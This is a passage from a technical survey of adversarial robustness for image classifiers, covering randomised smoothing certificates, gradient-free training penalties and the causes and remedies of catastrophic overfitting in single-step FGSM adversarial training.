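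This method does use the input gradient. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to a noise value is the original pixel value times the derivative with respect to the noisy pixel. Training uses this gradient to change the templates in the direction that lowers the loss, which makes the images easier to classify, whereas an attack uses it to raise the loss. Every batch updates the same templates, so they reflect the whole dataset rather than the weak points of a single image.

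Training with noise gave large gains only against attacks computed on another network. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, PGD-7 examples computed on an ordinary network reduced a second ordinary network's accuracy to 16.2% and the noise-trained network's to 72.6%. With 20 steps, the accuracies were 7.5% and 37%. When the attacker used the noise-trained network's own gradients, that network's accuracy was 8.8% under PGD-7 and below 5% under PGD-20. The noise probably made the network different enough from the one used to compute the attack to disrupt the transfer, without removing many of its errors.

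Panda and Roy accept that their method isn't a strong defence alone, and recommend combining it with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, adding learned noise to PGD training raised accuracy under white-box PGD-20 from 57.3% to 59.2%. The gain was larger on MNIST at ε = 0.4, beyond the training budget of 0.3. Accuracy rose from 27% to 55.7% under 40-step PGD, but only from 4.5% to 20.1% under 100-step PGD. Accuracy was still falling steeply as steps increased, so a longer attack might have reduced the gain further. These tests used no attack longer than 100 steps, and they predate AutoAttack.

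### Randomised smoothing

Noise is much more useful when the model also averages over it at test time. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) turn any base classifier $f$ into a smoothed classifier $g$. To classify an image, $g$ adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of many copies, classifies the copies with $f$ and returns the most common answer.

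Suppose that $f$ assigns the noisy copies to the winning class with a probability of at least $p_A$, and to any other class with a probability of at most $p_B$. The prediction of $g$ then stays the same for every perturbation with an L2 length below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. In practice, Cohen and colleagues set $p_B=1-p_A$, which simplifies the radius to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. If σ is 0.5 and $f$ sees a cat in 90% of the noisy copies, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. If $f$ sees a cat in 99% of them, it is 1.16.

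The guarantee works because a perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the shifted cloud still overlaps the original one. The share of votes for the winning class can therefore fall only so far. Cohen and colleagues prove that the worst possible base classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. With that classifier, the share falls to

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big).$$

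In the first cat example, the share starts at 90%, and a perturbation of length 0.4 cannot lower it below 68%, so "cat" still has the majority. A perturbation of length 0.64 can lower the share to 50%.

For a two-class linear model, the certified radius exactly equals the distance to the boundary. For the two-pixel model with weights (3, 4) and a margin of 10, dividing the margin by the length of the gradient gives an L2 distance of 10/5 = 2. With σ = 1, the model classifies 97.7% of the noisy copies correctly, which gives a certified radius of $\Phi^{-1}(0.977)$, also 2.

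The guarantee applies only to $g$, so a developer who deploys $f$ without the vote has no guarantee. The theorem depends on $f$ only through its vote shares, and a single point contributes nothing to an average over a continuous cloud. So $f$ may misclassify the original image, or one a tiny step away, without affecting the certificate. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) accordingly treats the radius as a lower bound on the distance to the smoothed classifier's nearest adversarial example, whereas a minimum-norm attack gives an upper bound.

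The vote also takes a lot of computation. Nobody can compute a neural network's vote shares exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, with at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. A prediction without a certificate needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the procedure abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. Even if the network gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the certified radius can't exceed about 3.8σ, because the number of copies limits it.

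The theorem holds however the developer trains $f$, but the radius is large only if $f$ recognises noisy images, which look nothing like ordinary training images. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained $f$ on images with Gaussian noise of the same σ, without computing any input gradient. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, they report the share of images that $g$ classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one stated:

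| Noise level σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, at the L2 radii where this σ did best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at a radius of 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 37% at a radius of 1.0, and 19% at 2.0 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 12% at a radius of 3.0 |

These results are consistent with the failure of noise in Goodfellow and colleagues' control, because the noise here is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values, so noise with σ = 0.25 has an L2 length of about 97, nearly 200 times the certified radius of 0.5. This fits the √d rule for random directions. In the MNIST control, the noise was at most as large as the attack. An FGSM perturbation with ε = 0.25 has an L2 length of 7 on MNIST, while smoothing with σ = 0.25 and 100,000 noisy copies could certify a radius of at most 0.95.

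Large noise lowers clean accuracy because it also hides the details that distinguish one class from another. In the table, clean accuracy falls from 67% to 44% as σ rises from 0.25 to 1.

Gradient-following perturbations improved even this method. In 2019, Salman and others combined adversarial training with Gaussian smoothing, which gave the best certified L2 radii at the time, according to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022). The certificate comes from counting votes and doesn't depend on any attack, so gradient masking can't explain the gain. Training with noise alone had left some sensitivity that training along the gradient could reduce.

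Randomised smoothing remained the standard method for L2 certificates for some years. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) still calls it the state of the art and describes denoised smoothing as a practical way to avoid training the base classifier from scratch.

### Sensitive directions from the activation pattern

Random noise doesn't depend on the network. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, instead use the network's weights and its pattern of active and inactive ReLU units to look for sensitive directions. Their training method never differentiates with respect to the input.

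The low-rank Householder expansion starts from the fact that a ReLU layer removes the negative entries of a vector $z$. For a given $z$, subtracting a single projection does the same:

$$\operatorname{ReLU}(z)=(I-vv^{\top})\,z ,$$

where $v$ is a unit vector along $z-|z|$, and $|z|$ is $z$ with all its signs made positive. (The name comes from the Householder reflection, which here turns $z$ into $|z|$.) For example, if $z$ is (2, −3, −4), then $v$ is (0, −0.6, −0.8). The dot product of $v$ and $z$ is 5, and subtracting $5v$ from $z$ leaves (2, 0, 0).

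Johnson and Rim make this replacement in every ReLU layer and multiply out the product. One term is the network with all its ReLUs removed, which is the same for every image. The other terms depend on the image, and each contains at least one of the projections. Together, these terms respond to no more input directions than the network has ReLU layers. With $z_\ell$ as the input to ReLU layer $\ell$, and $W_1,\dots,W_L$ as the weight matrices, each layer gives one direction in the space of images and one in the space of logits:

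$$\psi_\ell=W_1^{\top}\cdots W_\ell^{\top}\big(\operatorname{ReLU}(z_\ell)-z_\ell\big),\qquad
\phi_\ell=W_L\cdots W_{\ell+1}\big(\operatorname{ReLU}(z_\ell)-z_\ell\big).$$

The formula for $\phi_\ell$ leaves out bias terms. The MNIST network in the experiments has seven ReLU layers once its max-pooling layers are rewritten in an exactly equivalent form, so each image has seven input directions out of a possible 784.

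To test whether these directions matter, Johnson and Rim attacked an ordinarily trained network with AutoAttack, allowing perturbations of up to 10% of each image's L2 length, or about 0.92 for a typical digit. The attack succeeded on 28.01% of the test images. The success rate fell to 9.20% when they removed the part of each perturbation that lay in the seven-dimensional subspace, but only to 25.42% when they removed the part that lay in a random subspace of the same dimension.

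The training method uses only the logit directions and never perturbs an image. It multiplies each $\phi_\ell$ by a random number between −1 and 1, adds the result to the logits, and penalises the change in the prediction. The program rescales this penalty at every step to 1% of the ordinary loss. After training, the $\phi_\ell$ were about a hundredth of their former length.

An epoch took 12.7 seconds, equivalent to 2.8 PGD steps, compared with 110.5 seconds for PGD training with 40 steps. Single-step training was faster, at 7.8 seconds. These figures don't include the time spent on model selection, in which Johnson and Rim trained the network from 25 random initialisations and kept the one with the best validation accuracy.

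The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, with budgets expressed as a fraction of the image's L2 length. PGD training used a budget of 0.075.

| Budget | Ordinary training | Householder penalty | PGD-3 training | PGD-40 training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 99.48% | 99.53% | 99.43% | 99.46% |
| 0.010 | 99.17% | 99.27% | 99.19% | 99.20% |
| 0.020 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| 0.050 | 95.47% | 97.50% | 97.93% | 98.10% |
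| 0.100 | 71.47% | 88.47% | 92.75% | 93.69% |
| 0.150 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |

Johnson and Rim emphasise that their penalty matches PGD-3 training for budgets up to 0.020 and PGD-40 training up to 0.012. This is weak evidence, because at those budgets even the undefended network loses less than one percentage point of accuracy. The results at larger budgets are more informative. The penalty achieved 77% of the improvement from PGD-40 training at 0.100 and 73% at 0.150. It did less well against L∞ perturbations, a norm that none of the networks had trained against. At an L∞ budget of 0.15, its accuracy was 12.57%, compared with 47.76% for PGD-40 training.

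The robustness doesn't appear to come from gradient masking. At a budget of 0.075, the network kept 94.94% accuracy when AutoAttack attacked it directly and 98.47% when the attack's examples were made on the undefended network. Gradient masking would tend to make the direct attack the weaker of the two.

However, the PGD baselines may be weaker than they should be. On the undefended network, Johnson and Rim's own PGD attack succeeded on only 9.79% of images at a budget of 0.100, even with 20 runs of 1,000 steps, while AutoAttack succeeded on 28.01%. If the PGD used in training had the same problem, a better version would widen the gap. All the experiments used MNIST, and Johnson and Rim do not claim that the method works on larger images.

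### Whether these directions recover the gradient

The calculation of the input directions closely resembles backpropagation. Both multiply a vector by the transposed weight matrices, from later layers to earlier ones, but backpropagation also sets the entries for inactive units to zero at each layer. The first direction, $\psi_1$, is in fact an exact input gradient, though not of the loss:

$$\psi_1=-\nabla_x\,\tfrac12\sum_i \min(z_{1,i},0)^2 .$$

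Moving an image along $\psi_1$ therefore brings the inactive units of the first layer closer to switching on. Whether this raises the loss depends on the later layers and the label, which do not appear in the formula.

The expansion can't always recover the loss gradient. If every ReLU unit is active for some image, then $\operatorname{ReLU}(z_\ell)-z_\ell$ is zero in every layer, and so are all the $\psi_\ell$ and $\phi_\ell$. The expansion then gives no direction, even though the network is linear around that image and the gradient gives the exact shortest route to an error.

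Johnson and Rim also moved images directly along the input directions. At the budget of 0.100, this caused errors on 0.64% of images, far fewer than the 28.01% for AutoAttack, which finds its directions by following the gradient. Over a range of sizes up to three times that budget, the input directions caused errors on 7.79% of images, compared with 1.88% for random directions.

The projection test doesn't measure how much of a perturbation lies in the subspace, so it doesn't establish the closer link it seems to suggest. Many of the adversarial examples were probably just beyond the decision boundary, since removing even a random subspace with less than 1% of the dimensions restored the correct label for 9% of them. For such examples, modestly weakening the perturbation is enough to restore the label. The fall to 9.20% shows that the subspace contains a useful part of many perturbations,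 but not that it contains most of each one.

The training penalty may still act on the gradient indirectly. If we ignore biases, the seven $\phi_\ell$ add up to the difference between the network's logits and those of the same network with its ReLUs removed. The penalty is small when the margin is large relative to each layer's contribution to this difference. Training can reduce the penalty by shrinking products of weight matrices, and the input gradient contains the same matrices, with the inactive units set to zero. The method may therefore shrink the input gradient, as the gradient-norm penalty does, but without computing it. Johnson and Rim do not report the length of the loss gradient before and after training or its angle to the seven-dimensional subspace, which would test this.

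## Observed training runs: why single-step training collapses

Single-step adversarial training needs far less computation than PGD training, but a network can lose all its robustness partway through a run. Eric Wong and others named this failure catastrophic overfitting in 2020. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 on FGSM perturbations of CIFAR-10 images with ε = 8/255 and tracked its accuracy on test images. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% within one epoch, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% higher than under FGSM.

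A collapse makes the network fail under PGD on training images as well as test images, whereas robust overfitting lowers robust accuracy only on test images. A developer who tests the network only against the training attack sees accuracy rise.

Larger perturbation budgets make a collapse more likely. On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could train with plain FGSM only up to 6/255. Two-step PGD training worked at 8/255, but at 16/255 its robust accuracy averaged 9.9% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 14 points, so only some runs collapsed. On ImageNet, FGSM training didn't collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, the budgets that earlier work had used.

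### A gradient that leads to a harmless point

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* described an early form of the problem in 2017. FGSM training lowers the loss at the one point that FGSM reaches. The network can lower this loss by becoming robust throughout the perturbation budget. Because its weights also determine the input gradient, though, it can instead change the loss near each image so that the gradient leads to a harmless point. The paper compares this to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective without doing what its designer wanted.

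For example, let $s$ be the share of a full FGSM step that the attacker takes, and $u$ the share of a full-sized step in a direction at right angles to it. Suppose that the margin is

$$m(s,u)=1-8s+8s^2-2u^2 .$$

At the original image, the margin is 1 and falls steeply along $s$, so a linear estimate predicts a margin of −7 after a full FGSM step. The actual margin after that step is 1, and the network still classifies the image correctly. The slope along $u$ is zero at the original image, but a full step in that direction gives a margin of −1 and produces a misclassified example that FGSM training never includes.

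The paper found a similar pattern in an Inception v3 network that Alexey Kurakin and others had trained on single-step perturbations of ImageNet images. It plotted the loss along the signs of the network's own gradient and along an orthogonal direction, taken from the gradient of a different network. The loss curved sharply close to the image, and the gradient there was a poor guide to the wider surface. The table shows error rates with a budget of 16/256:

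| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Trained on single-step perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One gradient step, computed on Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Random half-step, then a gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

On the trained network, the attack did better when its first step was random than when it followed the gradient. Perturbations from another network also caused more errors than the network's own. The average input gradient was longer after single-step training, at 0.17 compared with 0.10, so a flat loss can't explain this. The cosine between single-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02.

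The single-step perturbations made on the trained network had also become weaker against other networks, so the network had done more than learn to recognise them. Inception v4's error rate was 39.2% on perturbations made on the ordinary Inception v3 and 31.1% on those made on the trained one.

The paper's remedy takes some training perturbations from fixed, separately trained networks, whose gradients the new network can't influence. Under attacks transferred from other networks, this lowered the worst error rate from 40.8% to 34.0%. It didn't make the network robust to multi-step attacks on its own gradient. These measurements all come from finished networks, so they don't show when the curvature appeared or how quickly.

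### Gradient alignment

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the curvature during training. Their gradient alignment is the average cosine between the input gradient at an image and the input gradient at a random point within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\,\nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)\Big],\qquad \eta\ \text{uniform in}\ [-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^d .$$

If the gradient is the same everywhere within the budget, the alignment is 1 and FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly. In the run that collapsed around epoch 23, the alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. The angle between the gradient at the image and the gradient at a random nearby point therefore grew from about 18 degrees to about 87 degrees, which is almost perpendicular. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations fell at the same time.

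Alignment is high at the start of training, which explains why FGSM works at first. For a very wide network with one convolutional layer and random weights, Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that the alignment is at least 0.5 at any budget. Their ResNet-18 started at 0.85.

They also produced a collapse in a network small enough to inspect, with one convolutional layer of four filters. After FGSM training at 10/255, one filter resembled a Laplace filter, which detects edges and amplifies fine-grained noise. On an ordinary image, the filter's ReLU units were mostly inactive, but slight random noise activated nearly half of them. The input gradient passes only through active units, so the noise changed it completely.

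With a single filter and equal outgoing weights, the alignment is the number of units active on both the original image and the noisy one, divided by the square root of the product of the numbers active on each. If one unit is active on the original image, and that unit and 49 others are active on the noisy one, the alignment is $1/\sqrt{1\times 50}$, or 0.14. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set the Laplace-like filter to zero, the alignment of the four-filter network rose from 0.08 to 0.71, about its level before the collapse. This ties the loss of alignment to that filter in this network, but they couldn't find filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

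### GradAlign and its cost

GradAlign adds a penalty to FGSM training that grows as the alignment falls:

$$\lambda\,\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\,\nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)\Big).$$

The penalty ignores the gradient's length, so the network can't reduce it just by shrinking the gradient. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared it with a penalty on the squared length of the gradient, and with CURE, which penalises the change in the gradient between the image and its FGSM example. The table gives average accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 50 steps of PGD with 10 restarts:

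| Training | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with gradient-length penalty | 46.69% | 13.64% |
| FGSM with CURE | 47.25% | 25.38% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| PGD-2 | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| PGD-10 | 50.04% | 33.24% |

GradAlign prevented the collapse in every run at both budgets. The networks trained with it kept 44.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 20.6% at 16/255, so their robustness wasn't due to gradient masking.

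Training with GradAlign took about three times as long as with FGSM alone because GradAlign, like the gradient-norm penalty, requires backpropagating through the input gradient. PGD-2 needs about 1.5 times as many passes as FGSM and gave slightly higher robust accuracy at 8/255. GradAlign is therefore most useful at perturbation budgets where PGD-2 also collapses.

GradAlign's success at 16/255 may not hold in every set-up. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, report that it collapsed in all three of their runs at this budget, with a final accuracy of 0.00% under PGD-10. The penalty weight λ could explain the difference, because the original experiments also produced some collapses when it was too small. Learning rate and training length may matter too, as the 2020 runs at 16/255 lasted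 only 30 epochs.

### Errors at less than the full step

The example above also has errors along the FGSM direction. Its margin is negative between 15% and 85% of the full step, so some smaller perturbations succeed even though the full step fails. Kim, Lee and Lee (2021) call this decision boundary distortion in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*. To measure it, they take the images that a network classifies correctly both before and after a full FGSM step, check 100 points along each path, and compute the share of images that the network gets wrong at any of those points.

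In a 200-epoch CIFAR-10 run that used FGSM from a random starting point, distortion appeared in epoch 22, when accuracy under PGD-7 dropped sharply. The distortion disappeared around epoch 45, and robust accuracy recovered at once. After about epoch 72, distortion returned and robust accuracy fell again, this time permanently. During this final collapse, the squared length of the input gradient peaked at about 35 times its earlier value.

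Kim and colleagues attribute the collapse to the fixed size of the training perturbation. Their method keeps the FGSM direction but tests several evenly spaced points along it, then trains on the nearest one that the network misclassifies, or on the full step if there is none. In the example, three test points would be enough, because the point at a third of the full step already has a margin of −0.78.

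No run with this method collapsed. With three test points, the network had 32.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 0.0% after training with FGSM from a random start, 34.8% with PGD-2 and 39.4% with PGD-7. Training took 3.9 hours, compared with 4.5 for PGD-2, because the extra test points need only forward passes. The network reached almost 100% accuracy under PGD-7 on its training images, so the method did not prevent severe robust overfitting.

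The method usually trains on smaller perturbations, especially early in a run, which could have explained its success. Kim and colleagues tested this by running ordinary single-step training with the same average perturbation size in each epoch, applied equally to every image. That run still collapsed, so the method's success depended on matching the size to each image.

But full-sized perturbations don't cause a collapse by themselves. Andriushchenko and Flammarion modified PGD-10 training so that every pixel value moved by exactly ε in one direction or the other, as in FGSM. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD-10 training. Training on full-sized perturbations is safe if the attack takes enough steps to find harmful ones.

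Collapse can also occur when the perturbation size is not fixed. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) trained networks on perturbations from a single step of L∞ DeepFool, which sets its own step length, and these also collapsed. To compare this with FGSM training, they drew cross-sections of the decision boundary along the training perturbation and along the direction that L2 DeepFool found. Before the collapse, the boundaries looked similar. Afterwards, the FGSM-trained network had a new boundary along the training direction, so small attack steps were more effective than large ones. The DeepFool-trained network had no such boundary, and larger steps were still more effective, but its training perturbations had become too short to cause errors.

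The length of DeepFool's L∞ step, $m/\|g\|_1$, shows how this can happen. With a margin of 2 and a gradient norm of 50, the step is 0.04 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. If the gradient norm at the image grows tenfold and the margin stays the same, the step shrinks to 0.004. DeepFool would then fail if the margin fell steeply at first but soon flattened out, because the step would be too short to reach the decision boundary. FGSM would fail if the margin rose again before the end of its fixed-length step. Both attacks rely on a single gradient where the loss is no longer nearly linear.

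### Easily learned features and hidden label clues

Curvature explains how the training attack fails, but not why a network develops that curvature. Guillermo Ortiz-Jimenez and others looked for a reason in the data. They modified natural images by adding features that were easy to learn and useful for classification, but not sufficient for robustness. Single-step training then collapsed at much smaller perturbation budgets than usual. They concluded that such features give the network a shortcut that leads to collapse. Another explanation, from 2025, is that the network loses cross-class features, those shared by several classes.

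Zhao and colleagues propose that the shortcut lies in the perturbation. They compare a collapsed network to one with a backdoor. To create a backdoor, an attacker adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some training images, and the network learns to assign a chosen class to any image that contains the trigger. FGSM computes its perturbation from the true label, so the perturbation could carry a clue to that label and act like a trigger.

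This would explain why the collapsed CIFAR-10 networks in Kim and colleagues' experiments classified FGSM examples more accurately (95.1%) than clean test images (84.5%).

To test for such clues, Zhao and colleagues kept a running average of the perturbation signs for each class and added a penalty that pushes new perturbations away from their class average. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255, the penalty raised final accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.00% to 14.76% for FGSM training with a random start. It prevented the collapse in all eight combinations of two networks, two datasets and two single-step methods.

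They take this as confirmation that the class patterns exist, but a penalty can stabilise training for other reasons. The penalty's printed formula also depends on the weights only through the signs of the gradient. The derivative of a sign is zero almost everywhere, so the penalty can't affect the weights unless the program substitutes another derivative. A separate measurement gives evidence against class patterns, because perturbations for different classes were clearly distinct in a stable network but overlapped almost completely in a collapsed one. Zhao and colleagues accept that any class pattern in the collapsed network is only a small part of the perturbation.

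They also found that collapsed networks have some convolutional weights far larger than the average in their layer. Penalizing these outliers kept all three runs stable with each of two single-step methods. An ordinary L2 penalty on the weights did not keep all three stable, and clipping the outliers left training unstable.

The outlier penalty also helped against a related kind of data poisoning, in which someone adds a class-specific pattern to every training image to stop networks learning anything else. The penalty raised clean accuracy from 10.1% to 86.5% with patterns of up to 6/255, but accuracy reached only 46.6% with patterns of up to 8/255. This supports a link between the poisoning and the collapse of single-step training at small pattern sizes, though the penalty could help with both even if their causes differ.

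### Weight drift, measured every 100 batches

Most of these studies recorded one measurement per epoch, which is too coarse to follow a collapse that takes less than an epoch. In a single-author preprint, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved the network's state every 100 batches while training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255. The network collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 with each of three random seeds.

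At every checkpoint he saved two sets of weights. One was the current weights $w$, and the other was their exponential moving average $\bar w$, which changes slowly:

$$\bar w\leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar w+0.0005\,w .$$

Before testing either set, he recomputed the batch-normalisation statistics. Without this step, the averaged network performed no better than chance. The table shows the two checkpoints on either side of the collapse, 100 batches apart:

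| Measurement | Current weights, before | Current weights, after | Averaged weights, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% | 44–46% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% | – |
| Cosine between training and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.75–0.83 |

Clean accuracy rose while robustness disappeared, so a developer who monitored only clean images would have thought training was improving the network. Testing with weak attacks was also misleading, since accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while the network was failing against PGD-10.

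The average is stable over 100 batches partly because $\bar w$ takes on only about 5% of the new weights in that time, and only about 26% even after 600 batches. Longer periods are more informative. Among eleven CIFAR-10 collapses in a public benchmark of fast training methods, the averaged network collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four and stayed robust until the end of training in seven. On CIFAR-100, it eventually collapsed in all nine runs for which Pan could recover the timing.

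The collapse also spread gradually through the images. Of the validation images that the network had classified robustly, 16% failed at least 100 batches before the median image. Those that failed early had smaller clean margins at the start, with a median of 1.02 compared with 1.62. Images failed in a similar order in a separately trained network, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

### Interpolating between the two sets of weights

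Pan then asked whether the training loss could have pulled the weights back. He moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones,

$$w(\alpha)=\bar w+\alpha\,(w-\bar w),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1,$$

and computed new FGSM perturbations at each point. He did this for six pairs of checkpoints from before the collapse and six from after it. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along every path. On the six later paths, accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 69–77% of its starting value, mostly beyond α = 0.6. If the averaged network starts at 45%, it ends between about 10% and 14%.

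Pan concludes that the weights drifted in a direction in which the training loss is nearly flat, so the gradient does little to pull them back and random variation between batches can move them further. This fits the earlier accounts, because a harmless FGSM perturbation gives the weight update no information about errors at other perturbations within the budget.

The 7.5% may understate how much the loss changed. Pan's training protocol uses label smoothing, which spreads part of the target probability over the wrong classes. At his setting of 0.4, a ten-class loss can't fall below about 1.4, while a network that gives every class equal probability has a loss of 2.3. If the measured loss includes this smoothing and is 1.8, a change of 7.5% is about 16% of the range between those two values. That is still small compared with the drop in robustness.

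His argument that averaging cancels the drift is weaker. He assumes that the drift has no consistent direction and that its squared size grows in proportion to the number of updates, as in a random walk. But the average position over a random walk also moves away from the start, with about a third of the variance of the final position. The averaged weights should therefore follow the drift with a lag, which fits the late collapses of averaged networks in the benchmark.

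### Resetting the weights

The remedy relies on the averaged network's robustness. After each epoch, the program measures accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 validation images. If accuracy is more than 8 points below the best result so far, the program replaces the current weights with the averaged weights. It waits at least three epochs between resets and allows at most five in total.

Pan applied resets to a modified single-step method that penalises differences between the network's logits on clean and perturbed images. Without resets, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed and finished with about 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. With resets available, none of four runs collapsed, and their average accuracy was 50.45%. The best earlier single-step method in the benchmark scored 50.10%. PGD training scored 44.33%, or 50.49% with averaged weights. A run took 1.05 hours, compared with about two hours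 for PGD training.

These results are less direct evidence for resetting than they seem, because the program reset the weights in only one of the four successful runs. The second seed collapsed without the reset rule and stayed stable with it, even though no reset took place. Pan notes that adding measurements to a run changes its random numbers and can change which seeds collapse, so the two sets of runs aren't matched pairs. The reported runs on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet needed no resets, so their results reflect the modified training method.

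Controls on the one rescued seed are more convincing. With a threshold of 10 points instead of 8, training was identical up to epoch 18, but the reset came one epoch later and the run finished at 7.94% instead of 50.61%. A reset at epoch 18 without any detection rule gave 49.99%. The reset can therefore rescue a run, but only if it happens before the collapse has affected the average too much. Detection also depends on robust accuracy falling on the validation images, and in one collapsed run it stayed high.

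Resetting failed for plain FGSM training. The final accuracy under AutoAttack was 38.34%, about the same as the benchmark's 37.28%, which already used averaged weights. When the number of resets was unlimited, training reset 68 times in 100 epochs. Pan attributes the failure to plain FGSM pushing the weights steadily in one direction, so that the average follows them.

This weakens the random-drift account, because the paired checkpoints came from plain FGSM training, and Pan says the drift isn't random for that method. The flat training loss can explain why the weights don't return to the robust region, but something else must first push them away from it.

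### Causes and symptoms

A change that accompanies the collapse could be its cause, its effect or another result of the same process. The cross-sections of Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli and the weight paths of Pan are observations, and can't distinguish these possibilities alone. Other experiments changed something during training:

| Change observed at the collapse | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
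| Gradient alignment falls | GradAlign | No collapse in the original runs; collapse in all three later runs at 16/255 |
| Errors appear at less than the full step | Train on the nearest error found along the FGSM direction | No collapse |
| Perturbations may carry a class pattern | Push perturbations away from their class average | No collapse in eight settings |
| A few weights become very large | Penalise outliers | No collapse in three runs with each of two methods |
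| Weights move away from their average | Reset to the average | Rescued one run of a modified method; failed with plain FGSM |

Several very different interventions prevent the collapse, so the success of any one doesn't identify the cause. A penalty on large weights may also keep the input gradient stable, and training on intermediate errors may remove the curvature that makes the gradient turn. The evidence is strongest for a shared intermediate step, in which the training attack stops finding harmful perturbations and the weight updates no longer correct the errors that the attack misses.

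Low gradient alignment is close to a description of that step, because it measures how quickly the gradient becomes unreliable. If it is also a cause, alignment should at least fall before robust accuracy does. In three runs that Pan measured every 50 batches, the cosine between the training and PGD directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse. In the paired checkpoints, however, the cosine was still 0.82 at the last healthy checkpoint. Part of the difference may come from smoothing the more frequent measurements, which can make a sudden fall look gradual.

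Ortiz-Jimenez and others induced a collapse by adding easily learned features to the images. Inducing a collapse tests a cause more directly than preventing one, and their result is good evidence that the data can trigger the failure. It does not show that the same kind of feature causes collapse on unmodified CIFAR-10.

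## Single-step training with noise or altered gradient steps

GradAlign can stop single-step training from collapsing, but it makes training take about three times as long as plain FGSM. Other methods keep FGSM's two forward-and-backward passes per batch and change the step itself. Some start from a noisy image, while others move pixels with small gradient entries less or not at all.

### The update rules

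Most of the noisy methods fit one formula, as de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues showed in *Make Some Noise* (2022):

$$\delta=\psi\Big(\eta+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)\Big).$$

Here η is random noise, α is the size of the gradient step, and ψ either clips the result or leaves it unchanged. Plain FGSM uses a step of size ε, without noise or clipping.

**R+FGSM**, from *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, moves every pixel value up or down at random by ε − α, then takes a gradient step of size α from there. The two moves can't add up to more than ε, so the result needs no clipping.

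**RS-FGSM**, which Eric Wong and others introduced in 2020, draws the noise uniformly between −ε and ε, takes a step of 1.25ε, and clips the total change to each value to the same range. In the same year, Leo Schwinn and others also added uniform noise before the FGSM step and combined it with a network layer that injects learned noise.

**N-FGSM**, by de Jorge and colleagues, draws noise from a wider range (−2ε to 2ε by default), takes a step of ε and doesn't clip the total perturbation, so a pixel value can move by up to 3ε. They treat the noise as data augmentation, like random cropping, and the noisy image as the starting point of the attack.

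**ZeroGrad**, which Zeinab Golgooni and others proposed in 2021, sets the smallest gradient entries to zero before taking the signs, so the corresponding pixels get no gradient step.

**Lp-FGSM**, the noiseless method of Mehouachi and Jabari, replaces the sign step with the best single step under an Lp limit:

$$\delta_i=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q-1},\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1 .$$

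With p = 2, this is a step along the gradient. As p grows, it approaches FGSM.

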